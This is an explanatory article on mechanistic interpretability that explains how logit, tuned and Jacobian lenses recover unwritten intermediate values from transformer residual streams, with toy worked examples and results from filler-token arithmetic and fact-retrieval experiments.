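# Interpreting intermediate computed values in transformer residual streams

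## What an intermediate value is and how it can be read from a model

Large language models often answer multi-step questions without writing down the steps. Asked for the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon, a model may print only "80". To get this answer, it needs 74 for tungsten and 6 for carbon. These are intermediate values, which are quantities that a model must compute or retrieve to reach its answer but does not write down. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse engineers the computations inside neural networks, have several ways of recovering such values from a model's internal vectors.

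Reading intermediate values is partly of practical interest. People who supervise a model often read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this only helps when the reasoning is in the writing. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied two large open models that retrieve facts and do arithmetic over rows of meaningless filler tokens such as dots. A human reader can't see the steps in the dots, so checking the steps requires looking inside the model.

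### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary and may be whole words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. A common word usually has its own token, while a rarer one is split into several. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A token's place in the sequence is its token position.

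The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for the token at each position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the same and earlier positions (never later ones), and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector. The result is a running total of the original token vector and every update so far, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream itself does no processing. Layers read from it and write to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless another layer deletes it, so a number computed at layer 20 can still be available at layer 40.

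DeepSeek V3, one of the two models that Brauer and colleagues studied, has about 60 layers. Its residual stream holds a vector of 7,168 numbers at each layer and token position. Each pair of layer and position is called a cell, so ten tokens of text give about 600 cells to inspect.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a prediction of the next token. It normalises the vector to a standard overall size, then multiplies it by the output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix and written W_U. This matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary, about 129,000 of them in DeepSeek V3. To get a token's score, called its logit, the model multiplies the token's row by the vector, number by number, and adds up the results. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the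 total.

### What counts as an intermediate value

Some intermediate values are facts that the model must remember from its training, like tungsten's atomic number, 74. Others are computed from numbers in the prompt. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 from left to right, a model needs 21 and then 42 before it can reach 49. An intermediate value can also be a name. In one question, Brauer and colleagues ask for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The answer is "h", but the model has to come up with Chandigarh first.

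The word "must" in the definition reflects the structure of the problem, not what the network actually does. A model could multiply out the brackets, add 8, 34 and 7, and reach 49 without ever forming 21. It could also have memorised the answer. Finding 21 inside the model is therefore evidence of how it reached the answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested this sum on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The values reached the top of the ranking in the order a person would calculate them: 21 at around 71% of the network's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

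### Present, found and used

A claim that someone has "read" a value from a model can mean that the value is present in an internal vector, that a given readout recovers it, or that the model uses it to produce its answer. A readout is any procedure that takes an internal vector and returns a word, a number or a description. Each of the three claims requires different evidence.

It is easy to show that a vector carries an intermediate value, but very hard to show that it doesn't. If a readout returns 21 on this sum and other numbers on other sums, the vector carries the information. If the readout returns nothing useful, the information may still be there in a form the readout can't detect. Elhage and colleagues found that the output matrix interacts mostly with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, so the other dimensions could hold a lot of information that a readout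 through that matrix would barely detect.

Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict a labelled quantity from a model's internal vectors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, that a probe can be highly accurate even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. To test whether the model uses it, researchers need to change a vector during the run and check whether the output changes as predicted, which is called an intervention.

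Gurnee and colleagues found that a value can be readable from a model whether or not the model's output depends on it. When they gave a model a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" ranked high in their readout whatever the task was. After they exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the vectors, the model named French as the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

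In the opposite case, the text had lines of a fixed width. The model broke its own lines at about the right column, so it must have tracked their length to some extent, but no number tokens appeared in the readout. When the model was asked how long the line was, number tokens appeared at twenty positions. The absence of a value from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model is not computing it.

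### The logit lens

The plainest readout reuses the model's own last step. As *What do your logits know?* (2026) recounts, a writer who goes by the name nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 as the logit lens. It takes the vector h from a middle layer and treats it as though it had come from the last one:

softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Because the residual stream is additive, *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) writes the final vector as the middle-layer vector plus the sum of all later updates. The logit lens sets that sum to zero, so it gives the prediction the model would make if no later layer added anything.

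This gives sensible words only if a direction in the middle of the network means roughly what it means at the end. Zhang and colleagues think this is often true of the residual stream because layers add to it rather than rebuild it, but they warn that in some models the representation rotates a lot from layer to layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that the assumption holds reasonably well in late layers and less well in earlier ones. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both try to fix the mismatch with a correction for each layer.

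Experiments have found that intermediate values often rank highly in this list, though nothing in the mathematics guarantees it. The formula produces a guess at the next token, and there is no obvious reason why a model about to print "49" should rank "21" highly earlier in its computation.

In a toy example, the residual stream has two numbers per position, the vocabulary has four tokens, and there is no normalisation. The model must add the atomic numbers of boron (5) and neptunium (93), so the correct answer is 98. At some middle layer, the residual stream vector is h = (1, 2).

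| Token | Row of W_U | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | (2, 0) | 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2 | 0.23 |
| "93" | (0, 1.5) | 0 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 0.62 |
| "98" | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 | 0.14 |
| "." | (−1, 0) | −1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = −1 | 0.01 |

The lens ranks "93" first and "5" second. Suppose that two layers built the vector: an early layer wrote (1, 0) and a later layer added (0, 2). Between the two, the logits were 2, 0, 0.5 and −1, and "5" ranked first with a probability of about 0.71. The later layer added something larger without removing the 5, so "5" fell to second place. A value can therefore fall in the ranking even when the vector still contains just as much of it.

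Normalisation would alter the probabilities more than the ranking. One common form divides the vector by the root of its mean square, here about 1.58. All four logits shrink by that factor, and the probability of "93" falls from 0.62 to 0.50 while the order stays the same. (Real models also multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, which can change the order.)

The toy example also shows that the lens can miss a value that is present in the residual stream. If we add a third number, so that h = (1, 2, 7), and every row of W_U has a zero in third place, the logits do not change. Later layers can still read whatever the 7 represents, but ranking tokens through W_U cannot reveal it.

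### How researchers score a readout

The strictest simple test of whether a ranked list contains the right value is whether its top token equals that value exactly. In the toy example, this test finds 93 and misses 5. Top-K recovery is more lenient and measures the share of examples in which the true value is among the K highest-ranked candidates. The difference matters in a real example from Lincroft and colleagues. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer-20 vector at the token "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, so a search for the city succeeds only when K is at least 3.

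The choice of K can change a headline figure substantially. On sums with one retrieved fact in DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues found the fact first in the combined token lists in 63.4% of examples and among the top ten in 96.8%. Both figures come from direct matching, which compares the list with the true value without using a language model to interpret the list.

When a question has two intermediate values, a scorer can require either one or both to be among the top K candidates. Brauer and colleagues require both, so the toy list fails at K = 1, which allows only one number, and succeeds at K = 2. For the same reason, their top-1 score for sums of two facts is 0.0% in every condition, regardless of what the models compute. The rule is still strict at K = 2, because one wrong candidate in the top two means failure. With 25 dots of filler in DeepSeek V3, one number was in the top two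 in 80% of examples and the other in 48%, but both were there in only 31%.

Many scorers also discard candidates of the wrong type before ranking. If the toy row for "." is changed to (0, 2), the full stop gets a logit of 4, and the top two tokens over the whole vocabulary become "." and "93". Among numeric tokens alone, the top two are still "93" and "5". Brauer and colleagues use this numeric-only ranking for their addition tasks.

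Restricting the readout to the permitted answers is sensible, but it makes a right answer more likely by chance. Curth and colleagues tested models on puzzles about family relations and report both whether the right word ranks first in the whole vocabulary and whether it ranks first among the fourteen permitted relation words. A random pick would pass the restricted test about 7% of the time and the unrestricted one almost never.

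It also matters how many cells the scorer may search. Gurnee and colleagues count a value as recovered if it reaches the top k at any layer of one chosen position, so every extra layer adds a chance of success by luck. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of model agents that give in to a majority, more cautiously averages over a band of layers fixed in advance and subtracts the rate at which an unrelated control name reaches the same rank. Its threshold is the top 100, which is only 0.04% to 0.08% of the vocabularies involved. Two recovery rates are comparable only if k, the pool of candidates and the set of cells are comparable.

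All these rules can be applied only by someone who already knows the true value. The toy list contains 93, 5 and 98, but it does not show that 98 is the sum of the other two. Gurnee and colleagues raise the same problem with real readouts, where a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related.

### Values that do not fit in one token

W_U has one row per token, so a vocabulary readout can only return tokens. Suppose a model's vocabulary has no "93" and spells the number as "9" followed by "3". At best, a single list would then have both digits near the top. A reader could not tell whether the number was 93 or 39, and a "9" alone might be the start of 90 or 987. Brauer and colleagues use ages, atomic numbers and other counts up to 600, which are small enough for one numeric token to match each value exactly, so their success rates do not carry over to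 seven-digit products.

The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues recovers concepts poorly when their names span several tokens. On a question whose unspoken intermediate step was photosynthesis, it produced the fragment "phot". On a transcript about blackmail, it produced "black", which a reader could easily mistake for the colour. Gurnee and colleagues tested 126 multi-step prompts whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, and counted how often the concept reached the top ten. The lens recovered single-token concepts well, but recovery fell sharply as the number of tokens increased. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help.

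Researchers mostly work around the problem of words that split into several tokens. Curth and colleagues drop in-law relations from their puzzles because most models split those words. *Silent Dissent* looks up the first token of each content word in a name and keeps the best rank among them, after removing tokens that two names in the same question share. Brauer and colleagues accept partial overlap. For a city or a chemical element, a token counts if it contains the name or is a piece of it, in English or Chinese, with a minimum of four Latin letters or two Chinese characters. A token that exactly matches an element's chemical symbol also counts.

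Rules that accept part of a word as a match catch many real hits but also accept some false ones. For example, "Chan" would count as Chandigarh, though it is also a surname. Dropping words that span several tokens avoids this error but leaves a test set of the values that a single-token readout handles best.

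## Turning a middle-layer vector into a ranked list of words

During training, the output matrix receives vectors only from the last layer. Anyone who applies it to a middle-layer vector has to assume something about what the remaining layers would have done. The logit lens assumes they do nothing. The tuned lens learns a correction from examples, while the Jacobian lens calculates one from the network's derivatives. The choice of lens affects whether the top-ranked word is an intermediate value, the final answer or noise.

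### Why the logit lens works better in late layers

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. This is roughly true near the end, because each layer adds its update to the residual stream. Two layers before the end, the vector is missing only two updates, and if these are small relative to the running total, it already points in almost the same direction as the final vector. At layer 10 of 60, it is missing fifty updates. An early layer also need not write a value such as 21 in the direction of that token's row in W_U, because a later layer can read the value from another direction and then write it in a new one.

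*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) measured how residual stream representations drift across layers in the open model Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance of their coordinates at each layer. Layers resembled each other less the further apart they were, and the last layer often differed sharply even from those just before it.

This problem is worse in some models than in others. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on the GPT-Neo family. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top token is often the input token.

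Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens gives some tokens too much probability regardless of the text. They averaged its probabilities over many inputs in GPT-Neo-2.7B and compared the averages with those of the model's final predictions. The gap was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. Measured the same way, the gap between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, is 0.0068 bits. A number near the top of a logit lens list may therefore rank high on every prompt, so it helps to check its rank on unrelated prompts.

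### The tuned lens

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a learned matrix A_l and a learned vector b_l for each layer l:

softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h + b_l))

The vector b_l represents the average of the missing updates, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix A_l converts the coordinates of layer l to those of the last layer. Training starts from the plain logit lens, runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and leaves the language model unchanged.

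The training objective is to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the model's final probability for token v, q(v) is the lens's probability, and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

This objective makes the tuned lens a poor tool for intermediate values. Take a prompt used by Gurnee and colleagues, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to get to "spider" before it can answer "8". If its final prediction puts nearly all the probability on "8", the sum reduces to −ln q("8"). A lens that gives "8" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, while one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Any probability the lens assigns to "spider" raises the loss because it leaves less for "8".

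The tuned lens can also predict a token before the model has computed the answer. If certain early signals tend to precede a certain kind of token, A_l and b_l can learn that association. Gurnee and colleagues saw this on a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the network's depth onwards, while their own lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". "Mars" also appeared in the tuned lens's lists at some layers, but ranked below guesses at the output.

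The tuned lens barely uses its input in the earliest layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that A_l is close to the identity there, and that almost all of the difference from the logit lens comes from b_l, which is the same for every prompt.

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to follow how a model's prediction of the next token develops from layer to layer. It still does this more accurately and with much less bias than the logit lens. The directions that most affect the lens's output also tend to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output.

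### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens starts from a small change to the vector h at layer l and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vectors at position t and at later positions t′. For a very small change, the effect is linear, and a matrix of derivatives describes it:

∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

This matrix is the Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the amount by which coordinate i of the final vector changes per unit of change in coordinate j at layer l. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices:

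J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

The average runs over all positions t, all positions t′ ≥ t in the same text, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The result is one square matrix per layer. In a model as wide as DeepSeek V3, it would have about 51 million entries. The readout then applies the matrix and the model's own last step:

softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h))

If J_l is the identity matrix I, then J_l h = h and the formula is the logit lens. The logit lens is therefore the special case in which later layers pass everything on unchanged.

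In the toy example from the introduction to the logit lens, h = (1, 2) and "93" ranked first. Suppose now that the later layers, on average, swap the two coordinates. J_l turns (1, 2) into (2, 1), and the scores change:

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit with J_l = I | Logit with the swap | Probability with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4 | 0.86 |
| "93" | (0, 1.5) | 3 | 0 × 2 + 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 0.07 |
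| "98" | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 0.07 |
| "." | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = −2 | 0.002 |

The top token is now "5". The vector is the same in both columns, and only the assumption about the later layers differs.

**Averaging over contexts.** A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word when a certain direction is active with the way the model uses that direction in that particular prompt. On the question about legs, a push towards "spider" makes "8" more likely, because later layers look up the number of legs. On a prompt about phobias, the same push might make "fear" more likely. In both cases, the push also makes the word "spider" itself more likely at some point. Averaging over prompts keeps this shared effect at full strength but shrinks an effect that occurs in one prompt out of a thousand to a thousandth of its strength. An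 association that is very common across the corpus would presumably survive the averaging, so the lens can still show some words that the model would derive from the current value.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's request, uses the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain the role of later positions. It says that models retrieve "basketball" as soon as they have read "Jordan", when "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. A lens that counts effects on later tokens is therefore more likely to rank "basketball" highly than one that counts only effects on the next token.

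Calculating the matrix takes fairly little compute. *Anthropic's J-lens* explains that each backward pass through the network starts from one coordinate of the final vector and returns one row of the Jacobian, so a prompt needs as many backward passes as the vector has coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted from ten prompts outperformed the other two lenses. The outside reviewer fitted a lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters, from four prompts in about an hour on eight H200 chips.

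### Does a derivative differ from a fitted line?

The usual explanation for the Jacobian lens's advantage is that it measures causation, while the tuned lens measures correlation. According to the outside reviewer, a regression that predicts the final layer's contents from a middle layer's picks up everything that later layers usually compute from them, whereas a derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off much further computation.

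Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that the two are closer than this suggests. Let y be the average of the present and future final-layer vectors, and treat it as a function of h. If h follows a Gaussian distribution, then the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line:

E[∂y/∂h] = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is ordinary least-squares regression, where Cov is covariance. So if residual streams were Gaussian, the Jacobian lens would be a kind of regression.

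The average slope of a function can differ from the slope of its best-fitting line when the input isn't Gaussian. Let y = x³, whose slope at any point is 3x². If x follows a standard Gaussian distribution, both slopes are 3. If x is either −1 or 1 with equal chance, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. A concept that is either present in a prompt or absent looks more like the second case.

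The theorem also treats y as a function of one vector. In a real prompt, the output depends on the vectors at other positions as well, and these correlate with h. A regression on h therefore attributes some of their effects to h, whereas a derivative with respect to h holds those vectors fixed.

Some direct evidence suggests that the difference matters in practice. Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" that can name words spanning several tokens. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that end just before the word would appear, averaged the model's vectors at that point, and adjusted the averages for the overall mean and covariance. They justify this with the same theorem. The template lens recovers long words about as well as short ones, unlike the Jacobian lens. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes outputs the model's final answer in early layers. It also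 needs a vocabulary chosen in advance and a few hundred passages per word.

Yan and colleagues measured the error of the straight-line approximation in Qwen3-8B and found that it shrinks as the source layer gets closer to the target. This fits the Jacobian lens's poor readouts in early layers.

### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues tested all three lenses on six sets of prompts: two-step facts, associations, questions in other languages, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. Each prompt has a known intermediate concept that is a single token, appears nowhere in the prompt and differs from the model's prediction. They calculated top-K recovery for many values of K and combined the results into one score, which is 1 if a lens always ranks that concept first.

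The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step facts and associations, and large on the other four sets. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and couplets. The readout positions in those two sets come just before a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token returns nothing useful.

On two-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the residual stream changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing either of the other lenses' directions. Swapping one concept for another along the Jacobian lens's directions also redirected the answer more often than swapping along the other lenses' directions.

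The order reverses when the lenses are used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens is worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens.

The differences depend heavily on depth. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found roughly this pattern:

| Share of depth | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
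|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | No meaningful words | No meaningful words | No meaningful words |
| 38–58% | Intermediate values begin to appear | Mostly noise | Eventual output |
| 62–92% | Intermediate values | Intermediate values, less reliably | Eventual output |
| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

The scoring rule probably helps the Jacobian lens a little, because a hit at any layer counts and a lens with more readable layers has more chances to get one. Gurnee and colleagues themselves call the logit lens "quite useful in practice" and think it captures much of the same content. A researcher who reads only late layers may lose little by using the logit lens. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, avoids searching over layers by choosing one in advance, two-thirds of the way through each network (layer 40 of 60, for example).

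It is less clear how much of the gain comes from correcting for changing coordinates and how much from looking at later tokens. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, lenses limited to effects on the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens, and according to the outside review, later tokens explain most of the gain.

Yan and colleagues found more mixed results on Qwen3-8B. They counted the cells in which an intermediate concept reached the top ten. Over six tasks, the full lens averaged 18.7 cells per prompt, and a lens built only from effects on the same position averaged 17.1. On order of operations, both averaged about 12.8. Removing the same-position effects instead lowered the count on that task to 6.2. Later positions seem to matter less for arithmetic than for tasks such as questions in other languages, where leaving them out lowered the count from 40.1 to 33.6.

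### The GPT-2 replication

One replication appears to contradict the comparison. It fitted Jacobian lenses to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. At the remaining layer, the Jacobian lens was better by a single rank.

The replication scored each lens by the rank it gave the model's own most likely next token on 60 prompts. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who found that the Jacobian lens did worst on this test. The test gives a lens a bad score for showing "spider" when the model is about to print "8", even though the lens is supposed to show such intermediate concepts.

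The replication also scored the next five tokens in the text, a test that should favor the Jacobian lens because it averages over future positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, however, the Jacobian lens gave these tokens probabilities at least e⁸ (about 3,000) times lower than the logit lens did. But most tokens that follow in ordinary text are not intermediate values of a computation, so testing whether a lens finds such values requires prompts where they are known, like those Brauer and colleagues used to compare lenses on DeepSeek V3.

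The choice of model also matters, because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 models, as does the way the Jacobian lens is fitted. In the replication, refitting with 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence, however, improved the Jacobian lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still far behind the logit lens. Vectors at the start of a text can be unusually large and distort the average used in fitting.

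The replication is good evidence against using the Jacobian lens to predict the next token in small models. It is still unclear whether the lens finds intermediate values in those models. The outside reviewer and two collaborators reproduced several of the original experiments on a larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts and dropping the first four tokens of each.

### Which layer to aim at

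The definition of J_l uses the last layer as its target, but the mathematics doesn't require this. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) treats the target layer as a free choice. Gurnee and colleagues use the last layer in their main-text formula, but their default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 targets the second-to-last layer.

Their reason is that including the last layer sometimes adds noisy tokens to the lists. They suggest that this layer may mostly adjust next-token probabilities and hold less meaning of its own, which fits the sharp change that Belrose and colleagues saw there. A layer that specialises in the output is an odd target for translating vectors if the purpose is to find intermediate values.

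The argument against targeting the second-to-last layer is that W_U is trained on vectors from the last layer. A lens with this target translates h into the second-to-last layer's coordinates and then applies W_U, so for the one remaining layer it makes the same assumption as the logit lens, that the coordinates don't change.

In Gurnee and colleagues' tests on Sonnet 4.5, stopping early slightly improved the recovery of intermediates, and results were similar across all the versions they tried. The outside reviewer also targeted the second-to-last layer on Qwen, but did not report a comparison with the last one. Stopping early looks like a sensible default for this purpose, but the evidence comes mostly from one model. Results from two Jacobian lenses are hard to compare unless readers know the target layer of each. *Jacobian Lens*, a public folder of ready-made lenses, has an explicit setting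 for the target layer.

Other variants change how the Jacobians are calculated or averaged:

- Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect. When they averaged only the strongest 20% of pairs, the number of cells showing an intermediate rose from 18.7 to 22.1. The gain was large on order of operations (12.8 to 17.4) and absent on two-step facts.
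- Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes it, sorts each layer's vectors into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster and combines the eight results with learned weights.
- Blank and colleagues' *R-lens* changes the backward pass. It treats some nonlinear parts of the network, such as the size factor in normalisation, as constants, so that errors build up less over many layers.

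The R-lens is most informative about early layers. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the first third of the network contains nothing that words can express or whether their Jacobian lens fails to read it. On the token "Jordan" in the basketball sentence, the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens showed it at layer 20. On "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 instead of layer 14. The Jacobian lens therefore misses at least some of what early layers contain that words can express.

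Finding "Japan" at layer 2 does not show that the model has started working on the question, since "sushi" suggests Japan in any sentence. Blank and colleagues tested whether the R-lens's directions affect the model's answers by removing them on 30 two-step questions. In nearly all of their models, this lowered accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's directions did. The R-lens had no advantage in recovering intermediates on the smallest models, and its advantage was greatest on the largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

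### How much of the residual stream the lens describes

Each token has a lens vector, its row of the matrix W_U J_l. Ignoring normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of this vector with h, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows.

A ranked list can be repetitive because similar words have similar lens vectors and so rank near each other. Sparse decomposition is an alternative that looks for a small number of lens vectors whose weighted sum, with positive weights, is as close as possible to h.

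In the toy example with swapped coordinates, the lens vectors are (0, 2) for "5", (1.5, 0) for "93", (0.5, 0.5) for "98" and (0, −1) for the full stop. The vector h = (1, 2) equals 1 × "5" plus ⅔ × "93", but it also equals ½ × "5" plus 2 × "98". The decomposition need not be unique when there are more lens vectors than coordinates. If only one lens vector is allowed, the best choice is 3 × "98", which gives (1.5, 1.5) and accounts for 90% of the squared length of h. The top-ranked token, "5", accounts for 80%, so a decomposition can pick out different words than a ranking of the same vector.

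Gurnee and colleagues usually allow up to 25 lens vectors. They chose this number by adding vectors until a new one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. They typically reached that point after about 25 vectors in the middle layers, and almost immediately in the first third of the network.

These 25 vectors account for only a small part of the residual stream, never more than 10% of its variance beyond what 25 random directions would explain. The share was similar when Gurnee and colleagues isolated the direction for a single concept. It was a median of 6–7% for ordinary concepts and roughly 10–15% for the unspoken intermediate steps of two-step questions.

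A small share of the variance can hold a large share of the intermediate values. In the three-number version of the toy vector, h = (1, 2, 7), the lens can describe only 5/54 of the squared length, or about 9%, but that part contains both of the numbers the model has to add. Gurnee and colleagues examined the rest in a real model using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split internal vectors into separate features. The features the lens could not describe were mostly low-level ones for syntax and bookkeeping.

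## Reading known intermediate values in controlled tasks

The most direct test of a readout is to ask a question whose intermediate value the researcher already knows, then check each cell for that value. Early work used two-step factual questions. To complete "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to identify Stevie Wonder, whose name is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Brauer and colleagues review two such studies from 2024. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues found that models identify the unstated middle entity, but found weaker evidence that they then take the second step. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues found the middle entity in early layers and the second step in later ones. When they copied a vector from a late layer back into an earlier one, up to 66% of the wrong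 answers became correct. In many of those cases, the model had probably stored both facts but identified the middle entity too late for the layers that look up the second fact.

### Four tasks with filler tokens

When a model answers immediately, there are very few positions to inspect between the question and the answer, so Brauer and colleagues added filler tokens there. Earlier results with filler were mixed. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced models' written reasoning with dots and saw no benefit. Pfau and colleagues then showed that small transformers can learn to use filler, but only with special training. Ryan Greenblatt later found that newer commercial models benefit without this training. Adding 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%.

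Outsiders can't see the internal vectors of commercial models, so Brauer and colleagues used two open ones, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They wrote four families of questions:

| Task | Example | Hidden value | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 35 | 54% → 72% | |
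| Two-fact addition | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter position | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | Chandigarh | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | A chain of nonsense variables | The middle variable | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

In the last task, the model has to compute the hidden value rather than retrieve it. In one prompt, "bec" is 50, "cad" is twice "bec" minus 21, and the model must calculate twice "cad" minus 29. The successive values are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129, and the hidden value is 79. The prompt also includes other variables as distractors, so the model has to follow the variable names. Kimi K2 got an easier version with smaller constants, so its score on this task isn't comparable with DeepSeek V3's.

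Each prompt included an instruction to answer immediately and five worked examples with the same kind of filler. For one-fact addition, the researchers kept only facts that the model got right at least three times out of four when asked for each one alone, so a wrong sum is unlikely to come from a fact the model never learned.

Dots, counting sequences and the alphabet helped about equally as filler. Accuracy on one-fact addition was about 10 points lower with scrambled sequences, and filler placed before the question had no effect. Accuracy rose with the length of the filler, levelled off and then fell at very long lengths. Not every large model benefits in the same way. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on letter position and nothing on addition.

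Filler also raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.5, a successor that Moonshot AI trained to reason in writing, from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition with its written reasoning switched off. The model also benefited from filler it produced itself. Its accuracy on equations rose from 28.7% with no filler to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots and 45.8% when it wrote 25 counting tokens.

The gain is smallest on two-fact addition in DeepSeek V3, which is also the task with the most detailed internal readings. With counting filler, 135 of 1,500 examples went from wrong to right, but the net gain was smaller, so a fair number must have gone from right to wrong. Still, the values a researcher finds among the dots, such as 74 and 6, come from a task where filler made only a modest difference to the answers.

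Attention patterns are another reason to examine the dots, because they suggest that information from the question reaches the answer largely through the filler. Without filler, the attention from the answer position to the question in DeepSeek V3 reaches 15.8%, peaking at layer 40. With filler, this falls to 3–4% at the same layer, while 13% goes to the filler if there are ten dots and 18% if there are a hundred. The dots in turn attend to the question and to each other. In either case, most of the answer position's attention (70–90%) goes to the instructions and worked examples.

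### Where the values appear

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and token position, keeping only the numeric tokens. For each of these cells, they calculated the share of examples in which the top-ranked number exactly equalled the value they were looking for. They plotted the shares as one heatmap of layers against token positions for each value.

On two-fact addition, the first addend is strongest near the start of the filler, and the second addend appears further along. The sum appears in the last layers, just before the answer. The same pattern appears in Kimi K2, with counting filler, and with 50 dots instead of ten. Without filler, the sum is the clearest value at the answer position, and the addends are weaker and not clearly separated. When the model answers wrongly, the addends are still present but the sum is missing.

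The strongest single cells come from the 244 of 1,000 ten-dot questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly:

| Value | Best cell | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First addend | The label "Filler:", layer 50 | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Second addend | One of the dots, layer 51 | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| Sum | Answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% | 88.1% |

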